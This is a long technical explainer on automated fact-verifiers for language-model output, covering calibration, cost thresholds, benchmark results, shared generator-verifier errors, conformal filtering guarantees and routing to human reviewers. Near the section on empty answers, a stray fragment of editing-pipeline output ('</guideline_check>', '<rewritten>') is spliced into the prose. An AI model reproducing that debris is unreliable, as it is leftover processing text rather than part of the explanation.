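The tester can also use the labelled sample to check whether the verifier's confidence scores match its accuracy. The tester groups verdicts with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share of its verdicts that were right. Suppose 100 verdicts have an average score of 0.90 and 75 are right, while 300 have an average score of 0.60 and 174 (58%) are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.02, and their average, weighted by group size, is about 0.05. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error, and its best possible value is zero.

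A well-calibrated verifier can still be useless. If 5% of claims are false, a verifier that gives every claim a 5% chance of being false is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell true claims from false ones. *HalluScan* (2026) found something close to this in practice. The best-calibrated detector had a calibration error of 0.083 but scored only 0.527 at ranking wrong answers above right ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another detector had a calibration error of 0.372 but ranked answers better, scoring 0.638.

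Poor calibration is easier to fix than a poor ability to tell true claims from false ones. If verdicts with a score of 0.9 are right 75% of the time, the operator can read 0.9 as 0.75. But reinterpreting scores cannot separate true claims from false ones that have the same score.

Confidence scores can be especially unreliable when a model is asked how sure it is. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test on chest X-rays, Qwen2-VL reported 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those responses contained errors. The calibration error was 0.411 for GPT-5.1 and 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash. These models were interpreting images, not checking claims, but a verifier that states its own confidence needs the same calibration check.

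Calibration also goes out of date. In the worked example, a claim with the same flag has a 67% chance of being false with one model and a 30% chance with a better one. An operator who upgrades the model should label a new sample.

### Setting the threshold

Most verifiers can be stricter or more lenient. The threshold is the probability of falsehood above which the verifier flags a claim, and the right level depends on what mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is false, *M* the cost of a missed error, *F* the cost of a false flag beyond the time spent reviewing it, and *R* the cost of a review. Passing the claim costs *pM* on average. Flagging it costs *R* + (1 − *p*)*F*, if the reviewer always reaches the right answer. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

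*p* > (*R* + *F*) / (*M* + *F*).

Suppose a review takes four minutes at $1 a minute, a false flag causes $2 of delay, and a missed error costs $60. The threshold is then 6/62, or about 10%. Nine in ten reviews near the threshold will find nothing wrong, but they are still worth doing at these costs. If a missed error costs $300, the threshold falls to 2%. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the false claims they see, *M* in the formula falls by 20%, and the threshold in the $60 case rises to 12%.

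The same costs can help an operator choose between verifiers. *HalluPeer* (2026) tested detectors on genuine scientific peer reviews in which experts had found 20 hallucinations. A specially trained Qwen3-32B caught all 20 but had a false-flag rate of 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 85% with a false-flag rate of 0.3%. If those rates held for 1,000 claims with 50 false, the total costs would be:

| Verifier | False claims missed | True claims flagged | Cost if a miss costs $60 | Cost if a miss costs $300 |
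|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | $3,000 | $15,000 |
| Trained Qwen3-32B | 0 | 210 | $1,460 | $1,460 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.5 | 3 | $637 | $2,437 |

The Qwen detector becomes the cheaper choice once a missed error costs more than about $170. It caught all 20 hallucinations, but 20 is too few to show that it never misses. A detector that missed one error in ten would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time.

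The operator should choose the threshold on one part of the labelled sample and measure the results on another, because a threshold will look better on the claims it was tuned to than on new ones. Hobbs and Hinson set their system's rules on a benchmark's development data, froze the system, and ran it once on the test data. The cost rule minimises average cost but does not cap the error rate, which would require the statistical methods used in filtering. Thresholds for routing must also account for the reviewers' accuracy.

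### How accurate the best verifiers are

LLM-AggreFact is a widely used benchmark for checking claims against a supplied document. Its test set has 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, all with human labels. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson reported an average balanced accuracy of 79.5% for GauntletScore, their company's system, level with the best model on the public leaderboard. The average hides large differences between types of claim. These are the best scores among GauntletScore and the six leading models:

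| What the verifier checks | Dataset | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in a model's reasoning | REVEAL | 91.6% |
| Text written from retrieved documents | RAGTruth | 90.5% |
| Long answers to questions | LFQA | 89.3% |
| Wikipedia sentences and their sources | WiCE | 87.1% |
| Multi-sentence news summaries | AggreFact-CNN | 76.5% |
| Answers to experts' questions | ExpertQA | 60.6% |

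Two of GauntletScore's models, each used alone, passed about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. If 5% of claims were false, only 24% of the claims flagged by a verifier with those rates would be false.

The benchmark also contains little of the reasoning that verifiers find hardest. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, found that most of the benchmark's examples only require finding a matching passage. Step-by-step checking was rare, at about 0.9% even in the dataset that used it most. In one of their examples, a document gives the boiling point of water as 212°F. MiniCheck-7B, a specialised verifier, rejected the claim that water boils at 100°C because that number was not in the document.

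Results on harder datasets confirm the weakness. In Seo and colleagues' 2025 tests, OpenAI's o1 had the best overall result when its prompt included a few worked examples. It scored 93.2 out of 100 on scientific claims but 75.1 on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and structured data. MiniCheck scored 59.3 on CoverBench.

Verifiers that read only search snippets do poorly on claims in research reports, because the evidence is often spread across a paper. Huang and colleagues found that SAFE, one such verifier, was right on 55.9% of these claims and accepted only 40.6% of the supported ones. Their own verifier, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions, was right on 87.2% with GPT-5. With the older GPT-4.1, it was right on 83.4% and cost $1.16 per claim.

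False claims that misuse a real source are harder still. Qwen3-32B, the best model that Ghafoor and colleagues tested, caught only 77% of the 84 claims that misrepresented genuine studies. Missing information is also hard to catch, since there is no wrong sentence to find. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested whether models could find missing steps in chains of reasoning. The models caught 31% of them with a general prompt and 79% with one that listed the types of error, both at a false-flag rate of 20%. A prompt aimed at omissions caught 90%, but the false-flag rate rose to 50%.

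Recent events are difficult for a verifier that relies on memory. Guo and colleagues found that models from 2023 and 2024 did worse on time-sensitive news and on claims made after their training. Some models invented evidence, including one that confirmed a false rumour about 12 killings in Jilin Province by citing a police report that did not exist.

A verifier that scores well in one field may not do so in another. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested systems built on open models. The system that scored highest on scientific claims, at 0.70, scored about 0.31 on social media posts about climate. Replacing the evidence the systems had retrieved with the correct evidence raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points, so much of the problem was in the search. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of hallucination detection, likewise concludes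 that results cannot be separated from the benchmark that produced them.

### When the human labels are wrong

All of these scores are accurate only if the human labels are right. In 2024, Google DeepMind compared SAFE with human annotators on about 16,000 facts. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE and the annotators agreed on 72% of them. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If that sample was typical, the annotators were wrong on at least a fifth of all the facts. SAFE's developers called its performance "superhuman", and it was also about 20 times cheaper than the annotators.

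The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not better than a professional fact-checker. The comparison was also limited to disagreements, so it could not reveal facts that SAFE and the annotators had both misjudged.

Experts make mistakes too. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims from research reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among them. The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Calling every hidden claim unsupported would have scored about 84%, because most were false by design. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts and evidence from AI verifiers, the specialists reached 90.9%. Including hidden claims is an easy precaution for any operator, because it measures the accuracy of the labellers as well as the verifier.

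Seo and colleagues audited 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks and found 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth among nine models. The number of examples labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 in the AggreFact-CNN sample and from 50 to 29 in the ExpertQA sample. These two datasets have the lowest scores in the table above, so some of the apparent failures there are probably labelling errors.

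Audits can also overstate a verifier's accuracy. When Huang and colleagues re-examined the cases where their verifier disagreed with the labels, its estimated accuracy on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. An audit confined to disagreements can only raise the estimate, because it misses cases where the verifier agreed with a wrong label. A fair audit should also include a random sample of agreements.

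### When the generator and the verifier make the same mistakes

A language model's errors are false statements that the model treated as plausible, not a random selection of false statements. A verifier built on a similar model may treat them as plausible too.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied a simple version of the problem, in which two models judge the same claims. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

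*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept 5 of every 1,000 false claims. If the first model accepts every false claim that the second does, both will accept 50. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for models' text outputs, both will accept 21, about four times as many as if their errors were independent. In the worst case the researchers tested, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

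Choosing a verifier from a different model family did little to reduce the share of false claims that both models accepted. With one way of reading the models' internal states, that share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another, the share rose slightly. The problem may get worse as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

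The danger is greatest when a model checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six fairly small models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers. The models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers on average. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when it was their own than when it came from another model, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5. At those odds, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own. Hiding the original answer and asking again did not solve the problem, because the model repeated the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

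Different verifiers can also wrongly flag the same correct claims. When Masimov and colleagues gave a stronger model the 235 correct claims that their verifier had wrongly flagged, it rejected 113 of them as well. Both models used the same retrieved passages, so poor search results could have caused the shared errors.

One way to find verifier errors without labels is to have the verifier judge a statement and its opposite separately. Gorbett and colleagues did this with pairs such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A verifier that accepts both has made an error. The test misses a verifier that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, so passing it is weak evidence of accuracy.

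Operators should measure the verifier's recall on real errors from the model they are using, as judged by people with access to independent evidence. Errors inserted by hand may be much easier for the verifier to catch.

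## Removing or softening unsupported claims automatically

When a verifier rejects a claim, software can delete the claim, make it vaguer, correct it from evidence, or decline to answer. These actions differ in how much true information they keep and in what happens when the verifier is wrong. The table shows each action applied first to the false claim that Marie Curie taught at the University of Vienna, and then to the true claim that she was born in 1867, which the verifier wrongly flagged.

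| Action | False claim: taught at the University of Vienna | True claim, wrongly flagged: born in 1867 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The answer no longer mentions her teaching | The answer no longer gives her birth year |
| Make vaguer | "Taught at a European university" | "Born in the 1860s" |
| Correct | "Taught at the University of Paris" | No change if the evidence is good, "born in 1876" if it is bad |
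| Decline | "I can't give a reliable account of her life" | The same |

Deletion adds no new statements, so it is the safest choice if the only aim is to avoid falsehoods. Vaguer wording keeps some of the content, but it must remove the error, and "taught at an Austrian university" would still be false. Only correction gives the reader the right fact, but it is also the most likely to turn a true claim into a false one. Declining to answer loses the four true claims in the Curie answer along with the false one.

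### Correcting a claim from evidence

Correction usually takes two models. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes the general design, in which a critic model comments on the draft and a refining model rewrites it. In *RH-RAG* (2026), a system for writing long documents, the rewriter receives the draft section, a list of the claims that failed the check, and newly retrieved evidence. The rewriter is prompted to change only the failed claims, and to remove or weaken a claim if there is too little evidence to correct it.

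The verifier's mistakes and the gaps in its evidence carry over into the rewritten text. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) notes that many correction systems use the same model to write and to check, and that many rely on a single search method. If the search finds only an outdated page, the rewriter may replace a current date with an old one.

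Masimov and colleagues measured this kind of damage in their heart-guideline system. The system rewrites rejected claims and rechecks the answer, which took 1.3 rounds on average. Across four versions, the verifier found nothing to reject in 96.2% to 98.8% of final answers.

An audit of 160 cases was less favourable. The original claim was wrong in 59. The system fully corrected 38 of these, narrowed eight and made four worse, and the other nine had unresolved or mixed outcomes. In another 15 cases the original claim was correct, but the verifier rejected it and the rewriter made it wrong. The system created about two new errors for every five it corrected. It also weakened 11 claims that were medically defensible but unsupported by the guidelines, until they passed the verifier.

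The final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier rejected. Of these, 49 were real errors, down from 284 in the first drafts, and the other 27 had been correct all along. But correction could not fix the roughly 450 errors that the verifier had missed. With those included, the total number of errors fell by only about a third, not counting any new errors that the verifier accepted.

### Declining to answer

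Declining to answer can greatly reduce the error rate. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compared two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, that each described the right subject in 38.8% of their answers. Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of cases and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma only about 3%. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both since replaced, declined about half. These tests did not use a verifier, but a rule that withholds an answer after a bad verdict also gives fewer answers in exchange for fewer errors.

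The benchmark's developers recommend that a model that declines to answer should also tell the user where to find reliable information. For example, a chatbot that cannot confirm Michigan's voter registration deadline could link to the state's election office, which would help the voter more than a guess or a refusal alone.

### Deleting claims with a statistical guarantee

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) shows how to limit how often a false claim gets through, which a threshold that minimises average loss does not do. It adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to bound how often a system will be wrong. The operator chooses a tolerated error rate, α. If α is 0.1, at least 90% of the filtered answers should contain no false claims.

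The method has five steps:

1. Collect *n* answers to questions like those the system will face, split them into claims, and have people label each claim true or false. These are the calibration answers.
2. Give every claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto's best method had GPT-4 answer the same question five more times and counted how many of those answers contained the claim.
3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest threshold that leaves no false claim, if the filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
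4. Sort these *n* thresholds and take the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. In each new answer, delete every claim that does not score above that threshold.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the filter ranks and removes claims by score alone, so only the calibration answers need labels. The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but the filter must then delete more true claims.

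Suppose an operator has 19 calibration answers and sets α to 0.1. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so the filter uses the 18th smallest threshold. Let the four largest thresholds be 0.75, 0.81, 0.89 and 0.97, which makes the 18th smallest 0.89. The new answer is the one about Marie Curie, and its claims have these scores: Warsaw 0.96, the physics prize 0.94, 1867 0.92, the chemistry prize 0.84, and Vienna 0.58. The result depends heavily on the target:

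| Target | Threshold used | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (α = 0.2) | 16th smallest, 0.75 | Warsaw, 1867, both prizes |
| 90% (α = 0.1) | 18th smallest, 0.89 | Warsaw, 1867, physics prize |
| 95% (α = 0.05) | 19th smallest, 0.97 | None |

With an 80% target, the filter removes only the false claim. At 90%, it also deletes the claim about Curie's chemistry prize, so the remaining answer is true but suggests that she won only one Nobel Prize. At 95%, it deletes every claim. Any higher target would require a 20th threshold, which does not exist, so the filter could meet it only by deleting everything. A 99% target requires at least 99 calibration answers.

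The reason the method works is simple. The new answer has a lowest safe threshold too, although nobody knows what it is. If the new answer is just another draw from the same source as the 19 calibration answers, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 are sorted. The chance that it is among the lowest 18 is 18/20, or 90%. Whenever it is, a filter set at 0.89 removes every false claim in the answer. In general, if no two thresholds are equal,

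1 − α ≤ P(every claim kept is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to whole answers and holds on average over answers like those in the calibration set. It does not mean that each answer has a 90% chance of being error-free. It requires the calibration answers and the new one to be exchangeable, as if they had been shuffled together.

Suppose 90% of users ask about famous people and 10% about obscure ones, and that 95% of the filtered answers about famous people are error-free but only 45% of those about obscure people are. The overall rate is then 90% and the guarantee holds, even though more than half of the answers about obscure people contain a false claim.

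The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, and an operator has only one. With 19 independent calibration answers and a 90% target, about one set in 12 would give a filter whose true long-run rate is below 80%. Mohri and Hashimoto split their data in half at random 1,000 times, and the rate had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the splits. Some of that variation arose because each test half had only 25 answers. A larger calibration set makes a long-run rate far below the target less likely.

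In these tests, GPT-4 wrote the answers. Before filtering, about 30% of its biographies were error-free. Filtering raised this to 80% but deleted about half the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, the error-free rate rose from 78% to 93%, with about a quarter of the claims deleted. On maths problems, it rose by about 15 percentage points, with about 10% of the steps deleted.

*Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) notes that how much a filter must delete depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones and on how many false claims the model makes. Newer models make fewer errors than GPT-4 did, so meeting the same target should require deleting less. If more than 90% of a model's answers are already error-free, a 90% target requires hardly any deletion, but that error-free rate is hard to reach with long answers. GPT-5 makes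 about one wrong claim for every three answers, and a model with that error rate would have more than 90% error-free answers only if its errors were concentrated in fewer than a tenth of them.

### Different guarantees for different questions

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) made the guarantee hold separately for groups of questions, such as those on different medical topics. Their threshold varies with features of the question and answer. The operator has to name the groups in advance, because a guarantee for every individual question is impossible without strong assumptions about the data.

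Cherian and colleagues tested their method on biographies of 8,516 people, grouped by how often readers viewed each person's Wikipedia page. Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold gave error rates that varied with a person's popularity. The new method stayed close to its target in every group by keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. However, Cherian and colleagues used a looser target, which allowed up to three false claims per answer, because their confidence scores predicted truth less well for biographies than for medical answers.

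They also tried to delete fewer claims by training a weighted combination of four confidence scores. On medical questions with a 90% target, this raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%, so the filter still deleted most of them.

Another option is to lower the guarantee when meeting it would remove most of the answer. When Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, it replied with the recommended age, the number of doses and the interval between them. A 90% guarantee required deleting almost all of this answer, but lowering the guarantee to 63% kept nearly all of it. The system chooses and reports a level for each question, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims. In tests on medical questions, it usually kept that many, and the reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and matched the actual rates well.

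The person asking about shingles gets a usable schedule, but the stated chance that it contains a false claim is more than one in three. That risk might be acceptable for holiday suggestions but not for vaccine advice, where it might be better to find more evidence.

### Deleting fewer true claims

In Mohri and Hashimoto's method, a single false claim with a high score sets the threshold for a calibration answer. If the verifier scores a few false claims far too high, the final threshold rises and the filter deletes many true claims in other answers. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposed MACI, which uses the scores of several claims together.

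MACI sorts the claims from most to least likely to be true and multiplies their probabilities one by one. If the five Curie claims have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.40, the running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.34. If the claims were independent and the probabilities exact, each product would be the chance that all the claims so far are true. A cut-off of 0.80 would keep the first four claims and drop the fifth, about Vienna. Because real probabilities are inexact, MACI sets the cut-off from calibration answers, separately for each group of questions. It combines probabilities from three language models, which tend to miss different false claims.

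With a 90% target, the three methods kept these shares of the claims:

| Answers to | Mohri and Hashimoto | Cherian and colleagues | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| Requests for biographies | 1% | 11% | 25% |
| Experts' questions | 13% | 17% | 15% |

All three came within about a percentage point of the 90% target, except that Cherian and colleagues' method left only 85% of the answers to experts' questions error-free. MACI clearly improves results on the medical questions and biographies, but not on the experts' questions. When Noh and colleagues raised the target to 95%, MACI kept 30%, 13% and 10% of the claims.

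They also compared MACI with the version of Cherian and colleagues' method that adjusts its guarantee. On biographies, MACI kept 28% of the claims and 90% of its answers were error-free, compared with 26% and only 72% for the other method.

Figures from different papers are hard to compare. Mohri and Hashimoto's method kept 2% of claims in Noh and colleagues' medical test. Cherian and colleagues, using Mohri and Hashimoto's scores with their own way of setting the threshold, kept 24% on the same collection of questions. Operators should therefore measure how much text survives in their own answers.

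### Claims that depend on one another

Filters that judge each claim separately can delete a step that a later step depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maths answer about points on a straight line. Step 1 finds that the slope is −3/2, step 2 also writes the slope as −9/(*p* − 2), and step 3 sets the two expressions equal. Mohri and Hashimoto's method deleted step 2 and kept step 3. Every remaining step was correct, but a reader could not see where the second expression came from.

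Rubin-Toles and colleagues had GPT-4o draw a graph of which steps in an answer depend on which others. Their filter kept a step only if it also kept everything the step depends on. They calibrated the threshold as before, but counted an answer as correct only if each step followed from the question, established facts or the steps before it. On maths problems, this method kept close to 80% of the claims when 90% of answers met the stricter standard, and nearly 90% when 85% did.

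Many of these answers were still incomplete. At the 90% target, only 64% of the error-free answers included a correct final result, the same share as with the older method.

One remedy is to return the filtered answer to the model and ask it to fill in the gaps. This reduced the error rate from 28% to between 10% and 14%, depending on the target. With answers from the older filter, the rate fell only to between 17% and 26%, probably because gaps in a broken argument are harder to fill. The guarantee does not cover the new text, because it has not been through the filter.

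The approach suits step-by-step reasoning best. When the researchers tried it on biographies, the graphs made no sense, because a person's birthplace does not follow from their profession.

### Making claims vaguer

Deleting a claim that is nearly right also removes correct information. If a model's confidence is high for the year of an event but not for the day, it can give just the year. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) turns this approach into a procedure with a guarantee.

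One system asks a model the same question 100 times and groups the answers by meaning. If asked when Brexit happened, the model might answer 2020 most often, and sometimes 2019 or 2016. The system starts with 2020, then adds the nearest alternative, 2019, even if 2016 is more common. A language model then writes a statement that covers the chosen answers and excludes the others, such as "Brexit happened in 2019 or 2020." Covering more of the answers makes the statement vaguer and more likely to be true. The system uses labelled questions to determine how many of the 100 answers the statement must cover to reach the target accuracy.

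This guarantee combines a limit on the error rate with the probability that the chosen setting keeps errors within that limit. It therefore accounts for the risk that the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance, whereas the guarantee in the basic version of conformal factuality holds only on average over calibration sets.

In tests on short factual questions and on 4,289 questions from Google users, accuracy stayed within the guaranteed range. Jiang and colleagues also report that a small model using their method was more accurate than GPT-4o on the short questions, where GPT-4o scored 38.2%. The grading accepted answers that were correct but less precise, so this does not mean that the small model knew more. Simply telling the model to be less specific worked badly, because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" whatever level of confidence the researchers requested.

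Jiang and colleagues then trained a model to rewrite claims without sampling 100 answers each time. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level. At a moderate level, it sensibly softened the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994 to "in the year 1994". At a higher level, it produced the uninformative claim that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate".

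Softening keeps every claim in some form, so the share of claims kept is always 100% and does not measure how much detail is lost. An operator also needs to know whether the vaguer answer still meets the user's need. "The deadline is in October" may be true, but a voter needs the exact date to plan. When the user can do without some precision, softening looks better than deletion. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) cites a study of long answers, *Selective Abstraction*, in which less specific wording could outperform deletion.

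### Empty answers and broken guarantees

An empty answer counts as a success by the usual measure because it contains no false claims. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested how much this inflates the scores of conformal filters. They gave models reference text that contained or implied the answer, so an empty output was clearly a failure. They measured how many outputs were empty and whether the rest had enough information to answer the question.

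text's absence, so none needs justifying.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
At high targets, the filters kept few true claims and often returned empty or nearly empty answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which covers questions that need several rounds of searching, describes the same trade-off between reliability and content. The filters caused only part of the lost usefulness, because some drafts in Chen and colleagues' tests already lacked the necessary information, which a filter cannot add.

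The guarantee also failed when the calibration data did not match the answers being filtered. Chen and colleagues calibrated filters for small open models on labelled claims that GPT-4 had written. The share of error-free answers fell below the target in several tests, especially at high targets and on maths problems. An operator who upgrades a model but keeps the old threshold creates the same mismatch, and could not tell from the filtered answers.

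In another test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Adding enough similar false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. The scores could not separate the planted errors from true claims, so the filter had to delete both.

The tests deliberately broke the assumption that the calibration answers resemble the new ones, so these results do not contradict the mathematics. The planted errors were also unusually hard to detect, because the researchers kept only those that a model accepted as something it might have written. Noh and colleagues tested a milder change by calibrating MACI on easier medical questions and applying it to harder ones. The share of error-free answers still fell below the 90% target, to between 82% and 88%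 depending on the group. Reweighting the calibration data to resemble the new questions brought the rates back to between 89% and 94%, but in one group it cut the share of claims kept from 55% to 27%.

Better scores would reduce the trade-off, but bigger models do not necessarily produce them. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters scored claims as well as one with 32 billion. On biographies, small entailment models often did as well as language models with less than a hundredth of the computing power. All the scoring models were open-weight and none was close to today's most capable models, so stronger verifiers may do better.

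### When deleting a true statement misleads

A filter can also produce a misleading answer while meeting its guarantee. One of Mohri and Hashimoto's prompts asked for a biography of John Estes. GPT-4 listed several people with that name and ended with a caveat that it was unclear which one the user meant. The filter deleted the caveat and everyone except Sleepy John Estes, a blues musician, leaving a short, confident biography of him. Someone asking about a different John Estes would have no hint that the answer might be about the wrong man.

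The filter removed false claims about the other people. Mohri and Hashimoto present the result as a success, and by their measure it was, since every remaining claim was true. But the filter also deleted the true caveat about how to interpret the rest.

The same thing could do more harm in medicine. One of Noh and colleagues' test answers compares the drugs amitriptyline and alprazolam. It correctly states that alprazolam reduces anxiety but is more likely to cause dependence and withdrawal symptoms. If a filter kept the benefit and deleted the warning, the answer would contain no false claims but would make alprazolam seem safer than it is.

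Filters that score a claim by how often it recurs across repeated answers may be especially likely to remove warnings and exceptions. A model asked about a drug six times will probably mention its main use every time, but a particular side effect only once or twice. The side effect then gets a low score even though it is true.

A dependency graph could help if it recorded that the benefit should not appear without the warning, because the filter would then have to keep both or delete both. Rubin-Toles and colleagues' graphs record only which steps are needed to derive others, so someone would have to define this other kind of dependence.

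### What people decide

A filter with a guarantee runs without human review of each answer, but people determine what the guarantee means, starting with how they label the calibration answers. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers from each dataset themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They accepted subjective claims and rejected claims they could not verify, and different rules would have produced different thresholds.

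Even careful labellers disagree about which claims are false. Two graduate students in Chen and colleagues' study agreed on only 73% of 200 claims from biographies. GPT-5 Nano's labels, which the main experiments used, matched each student's about 77% of the time. "No false claims" therefore means no claims that a particular labeller would call false. Cherian and colleagues obtained thousands of labels cheaply by having GPT-3.5 Turbo compare medical claims with a reference answer, so their guarantee is about that model's labels, which a doctor might disagree with.

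Guarantees for separate groups require more labels. If each group has its own threshold, as in MACI, a 95% target needs at least 19 labelled answers per group, or 380 for 20 groups, and considerably more for stable results.

The operator also has to choose α by weighing its consequences, because statistics can't determine the right value. On medical questions, lowering MACI's target from 95% to 80% raised the share of claims kept from 30% to 71%, but the share of answers with at least one false claim rose from 5% to 20%. Before choosing, the operator should read the same answers filtered at several levels, because the percentages don't measure how important the removed claims were.

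After launch, a reviewer should regularly compare a sample of original answers with the filtered versions, looking for lost warnings, conditions and caveats, and for true claims that the filter deleted or rewrote. The operator must therefore keep the original answers and a record of each change, including the verdict or score that caused it.

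## Sending uncertain cases to human reviewers

Routing sends reviewers only the claims on which the verifier's confidence is below a threshold. This can make the results more accurate even if reviewers are less accurate than the verifier overall, as long as they do better on the claims they receive.

### The routing formula

Let *A* be the verifier's accuracy on all claims and *s* the share of claims sent to people. On that share, let *h* be people's accuracy and *a* the verifier's. The combined accuracy is then

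*A* + *s*(*h* − *a*).

Suppose a verifier is right on 90% of 1,000 claims, and the operator sends the 100 least certain ones to people. If the verifier would have been right on 60 of those and people are right on 75, the combined accuracy rises to 91.5%. If people are right on only 55, it falls to 89.5%. People's accuracy on the other 900 claims doesn't affect the result, because the verifier decides those.

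Routing helps only if the confidence scores separate the verifier's likely errors from its other verdicts. If the scores carried no information, the 100 claims sent to reviewers would be a random sample, and the verifier would be right on about 90 of them. Reviewers who are right 80% of the time would then lower the combined accuracy to 89%.

For routing to help, people and the verifier must also make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) defines the "opportunity" as the share of items that people get right and the AI gets wrong, and the "risk" as the share that the AI gets right and people get wrong. Routing beats the AI alone only if the items sent to people include more of the first kind than of the second.

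Suppose the verifier is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 claims and people are wrong on 200. If their mistakes are independent, people will be right on about 80 of the verifier's 100 errors, and a perfect router would reach 98% accuracy. If people are wrong on all 100 as well, no router can do better than 90%. These figures are upper limits, because perfect routing would require already having the right answers.

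### The Google DeepMind experiment

Jain and colleagues tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as the truth. The verifier, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with web search, ran 50 times on each sentence. Its confidence was calculated from the usable runs, which averaged 33 per sentence.

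The reviewers were paid online participants, selected for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. Each sentence received about 5.5 ratings. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, compared with 87.7% for the verifier.

On the 280 sentences where the verifier's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the order reversed. The verifier was right on 60.5% and the majority of reviewers on 71.3%. The formula gives

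87.7% + (280/1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 89.3%,

which matches the combined accuracy that Jain and colleagues report. Routing produced about 30 more correct judgements than the verifier alone.

### What the reviewers saw

The researchers then tested whether the verifier's output could help people judge the sentences on which its own verdicts were poor. They divided new sessions among ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different combinations of the verifier's search results, selected quotations ("evidence"), reasoning, judgements and confidence score. The last group saw a "debate", two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

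Only the display with search results and evidence, but no reasoning or judgement, raised accuracy significantly. Reviewers who saw it were right on 73.3% of the 280 sentences. The paper gives the unaided group's accuracy as 69.3% in one place and 67.3% in several others. The lower figure fits the paper's breakdown of the results, so the improvement was probably six percentage points, not four. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and lowest, at 64.9%, with the debate.

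The breakdown also shows why the fuller displays failed to help:

| What reviewers saw | Accuracy when the verifier was right | Accuracy when the verifier was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the verifier | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and judgements | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

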